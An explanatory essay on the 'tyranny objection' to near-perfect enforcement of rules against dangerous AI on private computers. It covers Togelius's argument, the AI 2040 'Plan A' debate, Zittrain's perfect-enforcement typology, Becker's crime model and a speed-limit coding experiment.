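# The tyranny objection to perfect enforcement of rules on private computers, AI and robots

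## The objection and its five premises

The tyranny objection is an argument against rules that forbid some uses of computers. People own billions of machines that can run any program, so a government could stop every forbidden use only by watching or controlling what people do on those machines, and a government with that much power would be authoritarian. Critics have raised the objection against laws and treaties that would limit advanced artificial intelligence (AI), and more recently against controls on robots.

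The AI researcher Julian Togelius stated the objection most clearly in *AI safety regulation threatens our digital freedoms* (2023). He doesn't think advanced AI endangers humanity, but for most of the post he supposes that it does and asks what a law against dangerous AI would have to look like. His answer depends on a few facts about how people make and use AI models.

### Training, running, chips and weights

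A modern AI model is a long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, and a procedure for combining them with an input to produce an output. Training means finding good values for these numbers. The computer takes an example, calculates the model's output, measures how far it is from the correct output, works out which direction to move each number to reduce the error, and moves each one slightly in that direction. It then repeats this with the next example. Engineers call this method gradient descent.

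A toy model with a single weight, w, shows the arithmetic of training. Its output is w times its input, and w starts at 1. The only training example has an input of 2 and a correct output of 6. The model outputs 2, which is 4 too low. The squared error is (2w − 6)², and its slope at w = 1 is −16. Training moves w against the slope by a twentieth of that amount, which raises w to 1.8. The output is now 3.6, which is 2.4 too low. Another step raises w to 2.28 and reduces the shortfall to 1.44, and after a couple of dozen steps w is almost exactly 3. Large models work on the same principle, but they have billions of weights and vast numbers of examples, and computers do the sums in bulk by multiplying matrices (big tables of numbers).

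After training, the weights stay fixed. To run the model, the computer puts a user's input through the multiplications to get an answer. A single run takes a tiny fraction of the computation that training took. The developer trains the model once, and users may run it many millions of times.

Developers of large models do this work on AI chips, which are processors built for such multiplications and for use by the thousand in data centres. One example, Nvidia's H100, costs about $40,000 according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (2026), so an ordinary laptop almost certainly doesn't contain one.

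Many developers keep their models' weights on their own servers and sell access. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, so anyone with enough hardware can download, run and alter the model. The most recent open-weight models cost more than $100 million to train, according to Astral Codex Ten, but the developer has already paid for that, and anyone who downloads the model pays only to run it. A ban on training models would therefore affect very different people from a ban on running them.

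### Togelius's argument

Togelius starts with the comparison to nuclear weapons that supporters of regulation often draw. He explains why treaties succeed in limiting the nuclear danger. Uranium is found only in certain places, and mining it is slow and expensive. Enriching it takes special centrifuges that few manufacturers make and that have no other use. A weapons programme costs billions of dollars and employs thousands of people, so outsiders have a fair chance of noticing it. Anyone can find the basic design of a bomb online, but the design alone is of little use. Strict control also deprives the public of little, since nobody needs a personal reactor when large plants can supply the grid.

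He finds none of this in AI, which he describes as a loose collection of methods. Researchers have achieved similar results on the same task with very different methods. Planning, for example, works with tree search, constraint satisfaction or evolutionary algorithms. He also holds that recurrent networks, an older design, can perform about as well as the transformers behind today's chatbots. If a law forbade one technique, researchers would use another.

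He does not think a limit on model size would work either. One proposal was to restrict models above a certain number of parameters, but the next advance might come from many small models that exchange messages, a system spread across many computers, or one that keeps its knowledge in ordinary text and spreadsheets. All of these are data on a disk, and he noted in 2023 that a typical desktop computer had room for more data than the largest AI models contained.

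The last step starts from the fact that any computer can do gradient descent and matrix multiplication, which are basically high-school or first-year college mathematics. So a legislature that wanted its law to work would have to give some organisation blanket authority to monitor what people compute on their laptops and phones, and to stop whatever it currently considered advanced AI. The definition would have to keep changing as methods changed. Because people talk, write, film and read through computers, the organisation would end up looking into most of their lives. Togelius expects this monitoring to outdo that of the Stasi, East Germany's secret police. He wants governments to treat freedom to compute as part of freedom of speech, ban attempts to regulate large models, and regulate products by their purpose, such as credit scoring or cancer diagnosis.

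Much of the argument depends on Togelius's claim that any AI method can "in principle" run on personal devices. The claim is true, since a phone with enough time and storage could do all the calculations behind the largest model, but they might take longer than its owner's lifetime.

The other phrase is "effective" regulation. Togelius never says how much a law has to prevent to count as effective, and the rules he prefers would also miss some violations. Somebody could write an unlawful credit-scoring program on a laptop and no official would know. He doesn't infer that rules on credit scoring need a secret police, presumably because a few unlawful credit scores do limited harm. If a forbidden AI system could kill everybody, a few violations would be too many. The demand for near-perfect enforcement comes from this supposed danger, which Togelius grants for the sake of argument but doesn't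 believe in.

### The five premises

Stated in full, the objection has five premises. The rule could ban any use of computers, though most of the debate concerns AI.

1. Reach: people can do the forbidden thing on ordinary private machines.
2. Means: to prevent it there, the authorities must monitor or control what those machines do.
3. Tyranny: the power to do this is authoritarian in itself, or its holders would put it to authoritarian use.
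4. Perfection: the rule serves its purpose only if it stops nearly every violation.
5. Balance: the liberty lost would outweigh the harm prevented.

Therefore, governments should not adopt the rule.

Premises 1, 2 and 4 together imply that any version of the rule worth having requires control over private machines. Premise 3 is the judgement that this control would be tyrannical, and Premise 5 is that the tyranny is reason enough to reject the rule. The conclusion depends on all five. If only a large data centre can do the forbidden thing, inspectors can visit data centres. If officials can prevent it by limiting what manufacturers sell, nobody has to monitor homes. If courts and legislatures can keep the power in check, it may be intrusive without being tyrannical. If stopping nine violations in ten achieves most of the benefit, ordinary policing may be enough. And if the harm the rule prevents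 is large enough, a person might want the rule even if it brings tyranny.

The premises need different kinds of evidence. Premise 1 is about engineering, and whether it is true can change as hardware gets cheaper. It can also be true of running a published model but false of training a new one. Premise 3 contains two separate claims. The first is that a state which reads everyone's files is tyrannical even if it never misuses what it reads. The second is that the files would be safe with a perfect government, but no government is perfect. The historical record of what officials did with similar powers can support only the second claim, because only that one is a prediction.

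Togelius gives two independent reasons for Premise 5. He writes that avoiding such surveillance is worth sacrificing almost anything, and that no sacrifice is necessary because AI poses no credible existential threat. If the threat turned out to be real, a reader who relies on the second reason would have to reconsider the premise, but one who ranks liberty above nearly everything else would not, at least not soon.

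### Three conclusions

People who accept much of this reasoning reach three different conclusions. Togelius concludes that governments should not regulate the technology at all, a conclusion that depends on all five premises.

Others would adopt the rule and accept that some people will break it. They can grant that people are able to break it at home, that only surveillance would stop them all, and that the surveillance would be tyrannical, but they deny Premise 4. Tax authorities miss many cash payments, yet few people conclude that a tax law is worthless unless inspectors watch every sale.

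The remaining conclusion is that society should accept the surveillance because the danger is real. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has explored this possibility for technologies with which small groups could devastate civilisation. A defender of surveillance takes the opposite political position to Togelius but can accept his first four premises. Suppose someone with a home computer could train a model that would help him kill millions. Then the forbidden act is within private reach (Premise 1), and preventing it means controlling private machines (Premise 2). A state with that control holds authoritarian power (Premise 3). Since one violation could be a catastrophe, the rule has to stop practically all of them (Premise 4). The defender may regret Premise 3, but he doesn't need to deny it. He rejects only Premise 5, because he thinks the deaths prevented outweigh the liberty lost.

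This is awkward for anyone who uses the objection to defend liberty. Evidence that laptops can do dangerous things, or that every milder control has gaps, supports premises that both sides share. It therefore strengthens both the case for monitoring everyone and the case for leaving AI alone. Which case a reader finds more convincing depends on how dangerous they believe AI to be, so someone more frightened of it than Togelius could take his technical argument as a reason to monitor every computer.

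### From Bill Joy to Plan A

People were already drawing opposite conclusions from the same premises in 2000. That April, Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" in Wired. He feared that genetics, nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules) and robotics would let small groups, or a careless laboratory, release destructive things that copy themselves. He proposed "relinquishment", by which he meant that people should stop developing the most dangerous technologies and limit the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge.

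Joy drew the contrast with uranium 23 years before Togelius did. Ideas need no mining or refining, he wrote, and people can copy them freely. Joy concluded that control should be imposed early, whereas Togelius concludes that we should give up on it. Joy thought verification would be difficult but possible, under a regime like the one for biological weapons but "on an unprecedented scale". He expected strong resistance to the loss of privacy and freedom of action, and seems to have thought control was worth that loss. He did not call such control tyranny, so he is only a partial example of someone who accepts the first four premises and rejects the fifth.

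The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise + Peril*, agreed with Joy about the dangers but rejected his remedy. He argued that miniaturisation is leading every industry towards nanotechnology, and that many groups pursue it for different ends, so a government could not cancel it like a single project. He also argued that banning the whole field would drive the work underground and leave terrorists with a monopoly on the expertise.

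The charge of tyranny came a little later, in a prepared statement that Kurzweil submitted to a U.S. House of Representatives committee for an April 2003 hearing on a nanotechnology research bill. In *Testimony of Ray Kurzweil on the Societal Implications of Nanotechnology*, Kurzweil (2003) wrote that society could not give up nanotechnology without giving up essentially all technology, and that this "would require a Brave New World totalitarian scenario". The following year, in *Statement for Extropy Institute Vital Progress Summit*, Kurzweil (2004) repeated that nobody could stop genetics, nanotechnology and robotics without adopting a totalitarian system.

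Kurzweil aimed this objection at bans on entire fields. He was willing to support what he called "fine-grained" relinquishment, such as a guideline from the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation, that engineers should not build devices able to copy themselves in the natural environment. He also favoured designs in which each device has to fetch its copying instructions from a secure central server. He wanted oversight by regulators and computer-assisted surveillance by the police, and he expected the balance between privacy and protection to be one of the hard problems of the century. In his version, the totalitarian outcome follows from the breadth of the ban, so the argument is only a weak objection to a narrow ban.

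During the 2000s legal scholars asked similar questions about computers, often when writing about copyright and the digital locks that companies put on music and films. Jonathan Zittrain, for example, warned of perfect enforcement through devices that their makers can alter after sale. This added a possibility that Joy and Kurzweil had not dwelt on, which is that a state could order manufacturers to program their machines so that a forbidden act is impossible. The state would then not need an officer to watch every user.

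The spread of large AI models brought the argument back in 2023. In his newsletter From the New World, Brian Chau argues that AI is a process, like statistics or a programming language, and that politicians mistake it for an object like oil. He expects virtually every company to use AI within a few decades, so to license it, the government would have to send officials into each company to decide what software the staff may download and what formulas they may write down. He quotes the policy writer Jim Pethokoukis, who says that a department that managed AI would in practice manage the economy. Chau prefers to punish people who use AI to hack or defraud others, just as the law punishes fraudsters who use email and not the inventors of email.

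Chau is right about a licence that covers every statistical method. But a licence for only the largest models would involve a handful of firms, and Chau himself observes that the field ranges from programs one engineer could write in a night to billion-dollar systems. His conclusion extends to the narrow licence only if, as Togelius claims, people can get the same capabilities from systems the licence doesn't cover.

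François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the programming library Keras, attacked the narrow kind of rule in a November 2023 remark that the programmer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog. Chollet compared caps on the size or computing power of AI models to caps on the size of databases or the number of transistors in electronics. He called them pointless and predicted that they would age badly, though he could accept rules against monopolies and the reckless deployment of harmful applications. One weakness of the comparison is that a bigger database is not generally more dangerous, whereas supporters of compute caps want them because they believe that more computing power makes models more capable.

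Chollet objects that caps are futile and does not mention tyranny, but his objection complements Togelius's. Chollet can call a cap with gaps useless, and Togelius can call it a nightmare if the government closes those gaps by monitoring everyone's computer. A supporter of caps therefore has to show either that a cap with gaps still does enough good or that officials can close the gaps without looking inside private machines.

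Plan A was an attempt at the latter. It is the central recommendation of *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a research group headed by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, according to Semafor. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, until 2040, and they enforce the agreement by jointly controlling AI chips and data centres. Several critics called this an "Orwellian dystopia" or a "global panopticon". In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz counted authoritarianism among the ten leading criticisms of the plan. He denies Premise 3, answering that large problems often demand real restrictions and that not every restriction amounts to authoritarian rule.

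Astral Codex Ten denies Premise 2 instead, arguing that the plan burdens chip factories, large buyers and data centres but leaves people's laptops alone. The blog concedes that the plan's ban on training new open-weight models would restrict freedom, though nobody would search private computers for the old ones. It also allows that manufacturers might one day have to redesign consumer chips so that they cannot train AI. That alarmed at least one reader, who wrote that a lock on what he could do with his own computer was exactly what he was afraid of. For him, Premise 2 was still true, because chips would enforce the control instead of the police.

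Other critics doubted that governments would keep to the plan's safeguards. In the discussion of *AI 2040 is it actually a deal*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, one commenter argued that any plan to spread power widely could be changed slightly to let the governments carrying it out keep the power for themselves, and that they would always have reason to prefer that version. For instance, they could drop the plan's commitment to zero data retention, under which AI companies do not store what users write. One of Plan A's authors conceded in the same discussion that the two governments might start with the plan and then switch to a more authoritarian version. But he argued that the likely alternatives, short of a complete shutdown of AI development, were worse for surveillance, because fewer companies and countries would hold the most advanced AI and the public would see less of how they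 trained it. If he is right, Premise 5 needs to compare the liberty people would lose under the rule with the liberty they might lose without it.

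## What perfect enforcement is, and why laws are usually enforced imperfectly

According to Premise 4, some rules are worth having only if the authorities stop nearly every violation. Governments almost never enforce a law that thoroughly. Drivers speed, shoppers steal, and builders ask for cash to evade tax, and the police and tax inspectors catch only some of them. Whether the premise is plausible depends on what thorough enforcement would involve and why legislatures usually settle for less.

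### Detection, prevention and correction

Enforcement of a rule is perfect when the authorities prevent or punish all or nearly all of the violations people would commit if nobody enforced it. If e is the share of those violations that the authorities prevent or punish, perfect enforcement means that e is 1 or very close to it.

Perfect enforcement can work in three ways, which a speed limit can illustrate. With perfect detection, a camera on every road records every speeding car and the owner gets a fine. People can still speed, though most will soon stop. With perfect prevention, the car cannot go faster than the limit. Newly Possible's *Ideal enforcement* describes a thought experiment of this kind, in which every vehicle drives itself and its makers have programmed it not to speed. With perfect correction, the authorities change the machine after its owner has bought it. If a court ruled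 that a driving mode was unlawful, for example, the manufacturer would send out a software update that deleted it from every car overnight.

Detection requires a person or a machine to watch every driver. Prevention requires only that the government control the manufacturer, without any official knowing where anybody drove. Correction requires a permanent connection between the manufacturer and the car. The three also act at different times. A camera that records a fatal crash does not save the victim, although the certainty of a fine may slow other drivers down. If a single violation could be a disaster, perfect detection is not enough unless officials can step in before the harm happens.

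Enforcement can be perfect under this definition even if it harms innocent people. The economist George Stigler observed in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (1974) that the police could easily catch most guilty people if nobody limited how many innocent people they charged and convicted. Similarly, a government could stop all misuse of computers by confiscating every computer. So anyone who proposes perfect enforcement should also say how many lawful acts it may block.

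### Zittrain's typology and his critics

The law professor Jonathan Zittrain makes a similar division, but with different names for the forms, in *Tethered Appliances, Software as Service, and Perfect Enforcement* (2008), the fifth chapter of his book *The Future of the Internet*.

- Preemption means designing a product so that people can't easily misuse it. The owner of a Zune, Microsoft's music player, could send a song to another Zune, but the recipient could play it only three times or within three days.
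- Specific injunction means ordering changes to devices that people already have at home, as when a Texas court ordered a company to disable video recorders that infringed a patent. Such an order can single out one recording, one user or one period of time.
- Surveillance means that the device reports on its owner. TiVo, which made video recorders, could tell that viewers had replayed one moment of the 2004 Super Bowl halftime show far more often than any other part of the broadcast.

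The last two require a tethered device, one that its maker can inspect or change remotely after sale. Preemption doesn't need the connection, as long as the owner can't easily modify the device. Zittrain contrasts tethered devices with "generative" machines such as the personal computer, on which the owner could install any program, including ones its maker had never imagined. A government that wants to control what people do on generative machines has to tolerate many violations or pursue individuals at great expense, whereas it can control tethered devices just by pressuring a few companies.

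Several of Zittrain's worries are about power. Mass surveillance used to take a lot of people. Officers had to plant microphones, agents had to carry out raids, and landlords and banks had to cooperate. Any of them could refuse or tell the public. Surveillance through a software update needs far fewer people to agree. Drivers also notice when the police search every car in an area, and can complain if it happens too often, but they would not notice a search of their devices. And if a democracy can search a device with a warrant, a dictatorship can search it just as easily without one. Zittrain therefore suspects that the harm from better enforcement in unfree societies could outweigh the good from better enforcement in free ones. These worries support the version of Premise 3 that predicts abuse, because they depend on who will hold the power, now or later.

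Ryan Calo's *(Im)Perfect Enforcement* summarises the typology by separating designs that make punishment more likely, such as traffic-light cameras, from designs that make the act harder, such as speed bumps. It puts court orders that eliminate a practice in a separate category, and compares them to the government adding disulfiram, a drug that makes people ill when they drink alcohol, to the water supply during Prohibition. Calo adds another worry to Zittrain's, that some designs bypass the courts altogether. If nobody can commit the offence, there is no prosecution for a judge to review.

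Calo doesn't think all such design is sinister. New York City once bolted its rubbish bins to the pavement to stop people from stealing them, and he asks what harm that did. He also asks whether anyone who could make murder impossible would really choose not to. He considers where to draw the line an unsolved problem. The bolts seem harmless partly because they prevent one specific act and collect no information about people who walk past.

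Adam Thierer, who writes for a blog opposed to most technology regulation, thinks the danger is exaggerated. Thierer (2009), in *Cato Unbound Debate*, introduced the blog's readers to his essay on "the illusion of perfect control", in which he argues that the law professor Lawrence Lessig's prediction that software would become a means of control had proved wrong after ten years. In his reviews of Zittrain's book the year before, he had objected that it offered readers a false choice, since millions of people owned both an iPhone and an open computer. He wrote that some customers, especially older people, wanted a simple device that worked, that enthusiasts could still buy machines to tinker with, and that even the iPhone was opening up to programs by outside developers.

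In *Dr. Generative*, a friendlier review, Grimmelmann and Ohm (2010) also hold that what matters is whether the whole system of devices and networks leaves people free to create, not whether each device does. They add that Zittrain doesn't clearly separate devices that a company controls remotely from devices that people can't build on. By 2010, for example, iPhone users had downloaded three billion programs from Apple's store, yet Apple could still change the phone remotely. So a device can be very useful to inventors without being safe from perfect enforcement.

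Zittrain had already answered an objection like Thierer's from the lawyer David Post, who pointed out that 400 million open computers don't become less open when people also buy 500 million locked video recorders. Zittrain replied that people might move their documents, email and photographs to online services until they needed only a browser at home, and would then stop demanding open computers.

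The survival of open computers makes perfect enforcement harder to achieve through tethered devices alone. Zittrain says that it works only if people can't easily find open alternatives. In 2007, for example, film and technology companies introduced copy protection for high-definition discs, and instructions for disabling it on a PC soon spread. To prevent all copying, a government would have had to restrict PCs as well, which is the step Togelius expects regulators of AI to take.

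### The case for gaps

Even if perfect enforcement were cheap and honest officials ran it, it might be a bad idea, because legislatures write many laws on the assumption that officials will enforce them loosely. Hot Air's *Why robocops need to be less efficient than human cops* (2014) quotes the law professor Woodrow Hartzog, who says that the people who wrote speed limits expected the police to use some discretion. Peter Van Doren, in *Automated Regulatory Enforcement*, gives the example of Interstate 270 in Maryland, where the posted limit is 55 miles per hour and a driver who obeyed it would risk being hit from behind. He suggests that strict laws with limited enforcement might be "optimal hypocrisy". If cameras began to fine everyone who drove at 56, the law would become much harsher for drivers without any legislator having voted for the change.

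No speed limit is right for every situation, although Maryland could deal with the hypocrisy by raising its limit to a sensible number and then enforcing it. Somebody who drives a bleeding passenger to hospital at 80 miles per hour breaks the law, and most people would want them to. With perfect detection, the driver gets a ticket and can explain the emergency to a court, but if the car cannot speed, the passenger may die before the driver can explain. Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013) reports that Hartzog made a similar comparison at a conference that year, calling perfect prevention even more problematic than perfect enforcement. By "perfect enforcement" he seems to have meant perfect punishment.

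Loose enforcement also leaves room for mercy. Zittrain borrows an idea from the legal theorist Meir Dan-Cohen, who separates rules about how people should behave from rules about how judges should treat those who misbehave. The law can set a heavy penalty for everyone, and judges can then go easy on a person who acted under duress. People will not count on this leniency as long as it isn't advertised.

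Disobedience can also show that a law is bad. Calo imagines a Rosa Parks who can never get to the front of the bus, and a Henry David Thoreau whose tax the government deducts from his wages before he can refuse to pay it. Only perfect prevention blocks such protests. A camera that recorded Parks in the wrong seat would not have stopped her, and might have let more people see her protest.

Legislators can also learn from ordinary lawbreaking that a law may need to change. During Prohibition, an official commission found that the government could not stop people from drinking despite a historic effort, and repeal followed within a few years. The National Academies warn that when many drivers ignore a speed limit, the violations overwhelm the police and the courts, and officers may become reluctant to enforce it. Legislators who see this have some reason to ask whether the limit is too low,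 which they might never find out if every car obeyed it automatically.

Someone who respects the law will answer that a bad law should be repealed. Zittrain takes this answer seriously and concedes that people who dislike a law will want to keep it hard to enforce. He also concedes that their wish will not persuade anyone who likes the law.

His better argument for people who do like the law is that whoever applies it will make mistakes. The U.S. government once sponsored a service to help Iranians get around their government's internet censorship. To block pornography, the service rejected every web address containing "ass", including usembassy.state.gov. That mistake was easy to correct, but others might not be. Censors once banned *Candide* and *Ulysses*, and later officials lifted the bans. If the censors had been able to delete every copy, lifting the bans would not have brought the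 books back.

Strict enforcement can hurt the people it is supposed to protect. Zittrain points out that film studios at first opposed the video recorder but later earned a great deal from video rentals. For similar reasons, a television company may leave an unauthorised clip on YouTube while it works out whether the clip is theft or free advertising. The company could not make that choice if software blocked every such clip from the start.

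### The case against gaps

Many gaps in enforcement leave somebody unprotected. Hot Air also gives the example of a program that imitates police leniency by ticketing only one speeder in four. If a speeder whom the program had let off later killed someone, officials would have to explain that leniency to the victim's family.

Human leniency is also rarely random. An officer who can let any driver off can let off the drivers he likes the look of. Economists have found racial bias in some studies of American traffic policing but not in others, so the problem may be much worse in some police departments than in others. Calo reports that legal scholars including Edward Cheng, Neal Katyal and Elizabeth Joh have argued for more regulation through design because it discriminates less or works better. Zittrain agrees that traffic-light cameras discriminate less, since they can't give drivers special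 treatment for being rich or white. He is also much less bothered by cameras that watch a junction for one dangerous act than by phones and cars whose microphones the police could turn on.

Selective enforcement can also keep a bad law in force. If the police fine only people with little influence, legislators may never hear that a speed limit is too low. A senator who got a ticket every morning would probably try to change it. This weakens the argument from disobedience, but only for enforcement that detects violations rather than preventing them, because a senator whose car could not exceed the limit might put up with it.

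A lottery would be a fairer way to leave some offences unpunished. If every speeder had the same one in four chance of a fine, nobody could blame an officer's prejudices, and the government could make each fine four times as large to make up for the ones it didn't impose. The family of the person killed would still have cause to complain, but perhaps not about weak deterrence.

### Becker's model and the price of the last violation

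The economist Gary Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968, gave the reasoning behind such a lottery. He asked how many offences a society should permit and how many offenders should go unpunished. His answer is whatever number makes the total loss, L, as small as possible:

L = D(O) + C(p, O) + b·p·f·O

O is the number of offences, p is the probability that an offence leads to a conviction, and f is the size of the punishment in money. D is the harm from the offences minus the offenders' gains. C is the cost of the police and courts, which rises with p. In the last term, a fraction p of the O offences leads to a punishment of size f, and b converts this into a cost to society. For fines, b is about zero because somebody else receives what the offender loses. For prison, b is more than 1 because the prisoner suffers and taxpayers also pay for the guards.

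In this model, a person commits an offence if he expects to gain more from it than from anything else he could do with his time. Raising either the probability of conviction (p) or the punishment (f) makes the offence less attractive. Stigler writes that, as a first approximation, deterrence depends on the probability multiplied by the punishment. A one in ten chance of a $1,000 fine therefore deters as much as a certain fine of $100, but the government has to convict only a tenth as many offenders. Becker shows that if people cared only about this product, the cheapest policy would be to convict almost nobody and punish those convicted extremely severely.

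There are two reasons not to rely on very rare but very severe punishment. Becker cites evidence that offenders respond more to the chance of conviction than to the size of the punishment. If so, it is better to keep that chance well above zero. Stigler adds that worse crimes need heavier punishments. If the penalty for a minor assault is death, the attacker faces no greater penalty for murder.

The opposite extreme is seldom optimal under the model either. Becker says that a government could cut crime almost at will by pushing p close to 1 and making the punishment larger than the gain, but the cost of police, courts and prisons might outweigh the benefit. Even in 1965, when most offenders escaped, American governments spent more than $3 billion on police and courts. For seven major felonies, this came to about $2,000 per person arrested. The model implies that there is an optimal amount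 of crime (Fleury 2019, *Crime and Punishment (Becker 1968)*).

Imperfect detection also works better against repeated offences than against single acts. Stigler notes that if each offence has a chance p of being detected, the chance of catching someone at least once in n offences is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At 10% per offence, a person who offends twenty times has about an 88% chance of being caught, but someone who needs to offend only once has a 90% chance of getting away with it. A rule against a single catastrophic act therefore needs a higher rate of detection than a rule against shoplifting.

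An example with invented numbers and an invented cost curve shows how costs might grow as enforcement approaches perfection. Suppose violations would do $100 million of harm if nobody enforced the rule, and stopping a share e of them costs $1 million divided by (1 − e).

| Share of violations stopped | Cost of enforcement | Harm that remains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $2 million | $50 million | $52 million |
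| 90% | $10 million | $10 million | $20 million |
| 99% | $100 million | $1 million | $101 million |
| 99.9% | $1 billion | $0.1 million | about $1 billion |

Raising enforcement from 90% to 99% multiplies its total cost by ten. The government would spend another $90 million to prevent another $9 million of harm, so it should stop at 90%.

A more harmful violation would justify more enforcement. If H is the harm without enforcement, k is the $1 million, and x is the share of violations that the government fails to stop, then the total of harm and enforcement spending is Hx + k/x, which is smallest when x is the square root of k/H. The harm must therefore be a hundred times greater, or $10 billion, before stopping 99% of violations is the best choice, and a hundred times greater again, or $1 trillion, before stopping 99.9% is. On this curve, no finite harm would justify stopping every violation.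 This calculation does not estimate how much harm a forbidden AI system might do.

The curve is most plausible when people do the enforcing, since the last few offenders tend to be the ones who hide best. It may be much flatter when software does the enforcing. Once every car has a working speed limiter, the last speeder may cost no more to stop than the first. Detection is getting cheaper too. *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* describes a security robot, the K5, that can scan 1,500 number plates a minute. If machines make C small enough, Becker's reason for leaving gaps in enforcement mostly disappears, and people who want gaps must rely on the arguments about mistakes, emergencies and liberty. Becker's C doesn't include lost liberty, but one could add it to the total as another loss. Premise 5 amounts to the claim that, for some rules, this loss would be larger than all the others.

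A law can also do a lot of good when its enforcement falls well short of 100%. In *Every law is unenforceable*, Adam Kotsko responds to complaints that nobody could enforce a near-total ban on AI at Berkeley's law school. People commit murder every day, he writes, and nobody concludes that murder should be legal. He bans AI in his own courses and is sure he has missed some papers written with it. But the ban at least forces students to hide their AI use and shows them that the college considers it wrong. This is a good reply to Premise 4 for most laws, because each murder or act of cheating prevented is worth something by itself. The reply would not work for a rule whose whole benefit a single violation could destroy.

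### One speed limit, 52 programs

So far, a "violation" has meant something that everyone would recognise. In 2013 Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog, John Nelson and Greg Conti presented an experiment that casts doubt on this even for speeding, one of the simplest offences. A blog post from the Oxford Uehiro Centre explains that speeding is a strict liability offence, so a driver who speeds is liable whatever the reason.

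The researchers put a sensor in a late-model car and recorded its speed during an hour-long commute. They gave the data to 52 programmers, who each independently wrote a program that compared the car's speed with the limit and issued mock tickets. Beyer (2023), in *Can We Harness AI?*, describes the programmers as computer science students and gives the limit as 55 miles per hour. The researchers told one group to apply the letter of the law, which would mean ticketing every violation. A program written to follow the law's intent could overlook minor violations.

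The programs all received the same data about the same journey, but the number of tickets they issued ranged from none at all to one for every sensor reading above the limit. Robohub reports that the researchers attributed the difference to the assumptions and legal interpretations that the programmers had to supply.

A sensor might record a car's speed once a second. Suppose the car travels at 57 miles per hour for three minutes, slows for a moment to 54, which is below the limit, and then does 57 for another two minutes. A program that treats every reading above the limit as an offence issues 300 tickets. One that treats each continuous stretch of speeding as an offence issues two, one that allows a single ticket per journey issues one, and one that ignores speeds below 60 issues none. A police officer with a speed gun rarely has to choose between these rules because he sees the car only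 briefly. Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013) lists some of the questions that continuous data raises, including whether a driver who speeds for longer has committed a worse offence.

When the researchers asked the programmers whether they would drive on roads policed by their own programs, the programmers said no, though one said she would if she could build in a secret exemption for herself. Stanford CIS's *If you hate red-light cameras, you'll really hate speeding ticket robots* quotes Hartzog's conclusion that turning a simple law into code is "significantly more complicated than one thought". MIT Computational Law Report's *The Legacy of Hammurabi* (2025) observes that people can agree on general principles and still disagree about how to apply them in specific situations.

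This was a classroom-sized exercise, and a better specification would have removed much of the variation. A legislature could specify, for instance, one ticket for each stretch of more than ten seconds above 60. The researchers proposed that a committee set standards for such systems and that the public be able to inspect the code. Harry Surden, who led the conference discussion, pointed out that the tax program TurboTax already makes many legal judgements that the U.S. tax authority accepts more or less without question.

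The experiment therefore suggests that somebody has to decide what the law means before anyone can measure e. It is only weak evidence that computers can't enforce a law. The person who decides what the law means has more influence than any traffic officer, because the decision applies to every driver. Speed is at least a number, whereas a ban on advanced AI would need a definition of advanced AI, which Togelius expects to keep changing.

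### AI as an enforcer of ordinary law

The programs in the experiment only had to compare speeds. Newer AI systems can recognise faces and interpret text, so governments and companies could use them to enforce laws that involve more than a single measurement. *AI and Microdirectives*, a 2023 essay by the security researcher Bruce Schneier and Jon Penney, describes New York businesses that use facial recognition to identify shoplifters. They then consider a more ambitious system that would tell people what the law requires of them as they go about their day.

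The legal scholars Anthony Casey and Anthony Niblett call such instructions "microdirectives". Whereas a speed limit applies to every driver on a road, a microdirective would tell one driver how fast to go this morning, given the circumstances. Schneier and Penney consider automated copyright complaints an existing example. Under the U.S. Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a program that finds what looks like a stolen film clip can send a notice telling the recipient to remove it or show that it is lawful.

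Microdirectives could in principle solve the problem of the bleeding passenger by setting that driver's speed limit at 80 and everyone else's at 55. Timothy Robinson's *A Normative Evaluation of Algorithmic Law* describes law of this general kind, in which an algorithm fits the rule to the person and the facts to produce a chosen balance of outcomes. But the system would have to detect that somebody in the car was bleeding, whereas a traffic camera only has to measure the car's speed. The more sensible exceptions a law contains, the more information about people's lives a machine needs to apply them, so a crude law is easier to enforce without spying on people.

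Schneier and Penney think that automatically enforcing most laws would require surveillance almost everywhere. They also cite research, some of it Penney's, which found that legal threats that an authority addresses to people personally can make them much less willing to speak or act freely. Someone who receives an official message about what they may write might write nothing, even if the message permits them to write.

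People would also find it hard to challenge the machine's decisions. American courts have found serious flaws in breathalysers, which are far simpler than an AI system, yet defendants have struggled to get access to the devices and their software. Courts have ordered manufacturers to hand them over in only a few cases, usually after years of litigation. An AI company would have similar commercial reasons for secrecy, and its own engineers might not be able to explain the decision. Copyright enforcement has already produced many such disputes. At the 2013 conference, an audience member complained that automatic systems on platforms such as YouTube often remove lawful material, and Surden answered that appealing a removal should be as easy as making one.

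The essay is mostly a warning about a possible future, and copyright notices are its only example of microdirectives already in use. Schneier and Penney want legislators to ban the kinds of surveillance that would make such a system possible and to require that AI systems used in law be explainable. They would allow automated personal enforcement in areas such as routine administration, where it is less likely to deter people from exercising their rights. Elsewhere, governments would deliberately let some offenders go even though they had the technology to catch them.

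## Whether dangerous AI can be built or run on privately owned machines

A government can safely let some offenders go only if no single offender can do enormous harm, so it matters what one person with a home computer can do with AI. Premise 1 (reach) holds only if that person can build or run dangerous AI in a useful time, not just in principle. That depends mostly on whether they want to train a new model or run one somebody else has trained.

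### One graphics card against a frontier model

Engineers measure training in operations, meaning single multiplications or additions. To process one token (a word or part of a word), a typical model uses each weight in one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more operations per weight. The total is roughly six operations per weight per token, so training a model with 10 billion weights on a trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²² operations.

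The largest models, called frontier models, take thousands of times more computation to train. The comparisons in Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) imply that training Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, took roughly 5 × 10²⁶ operations.

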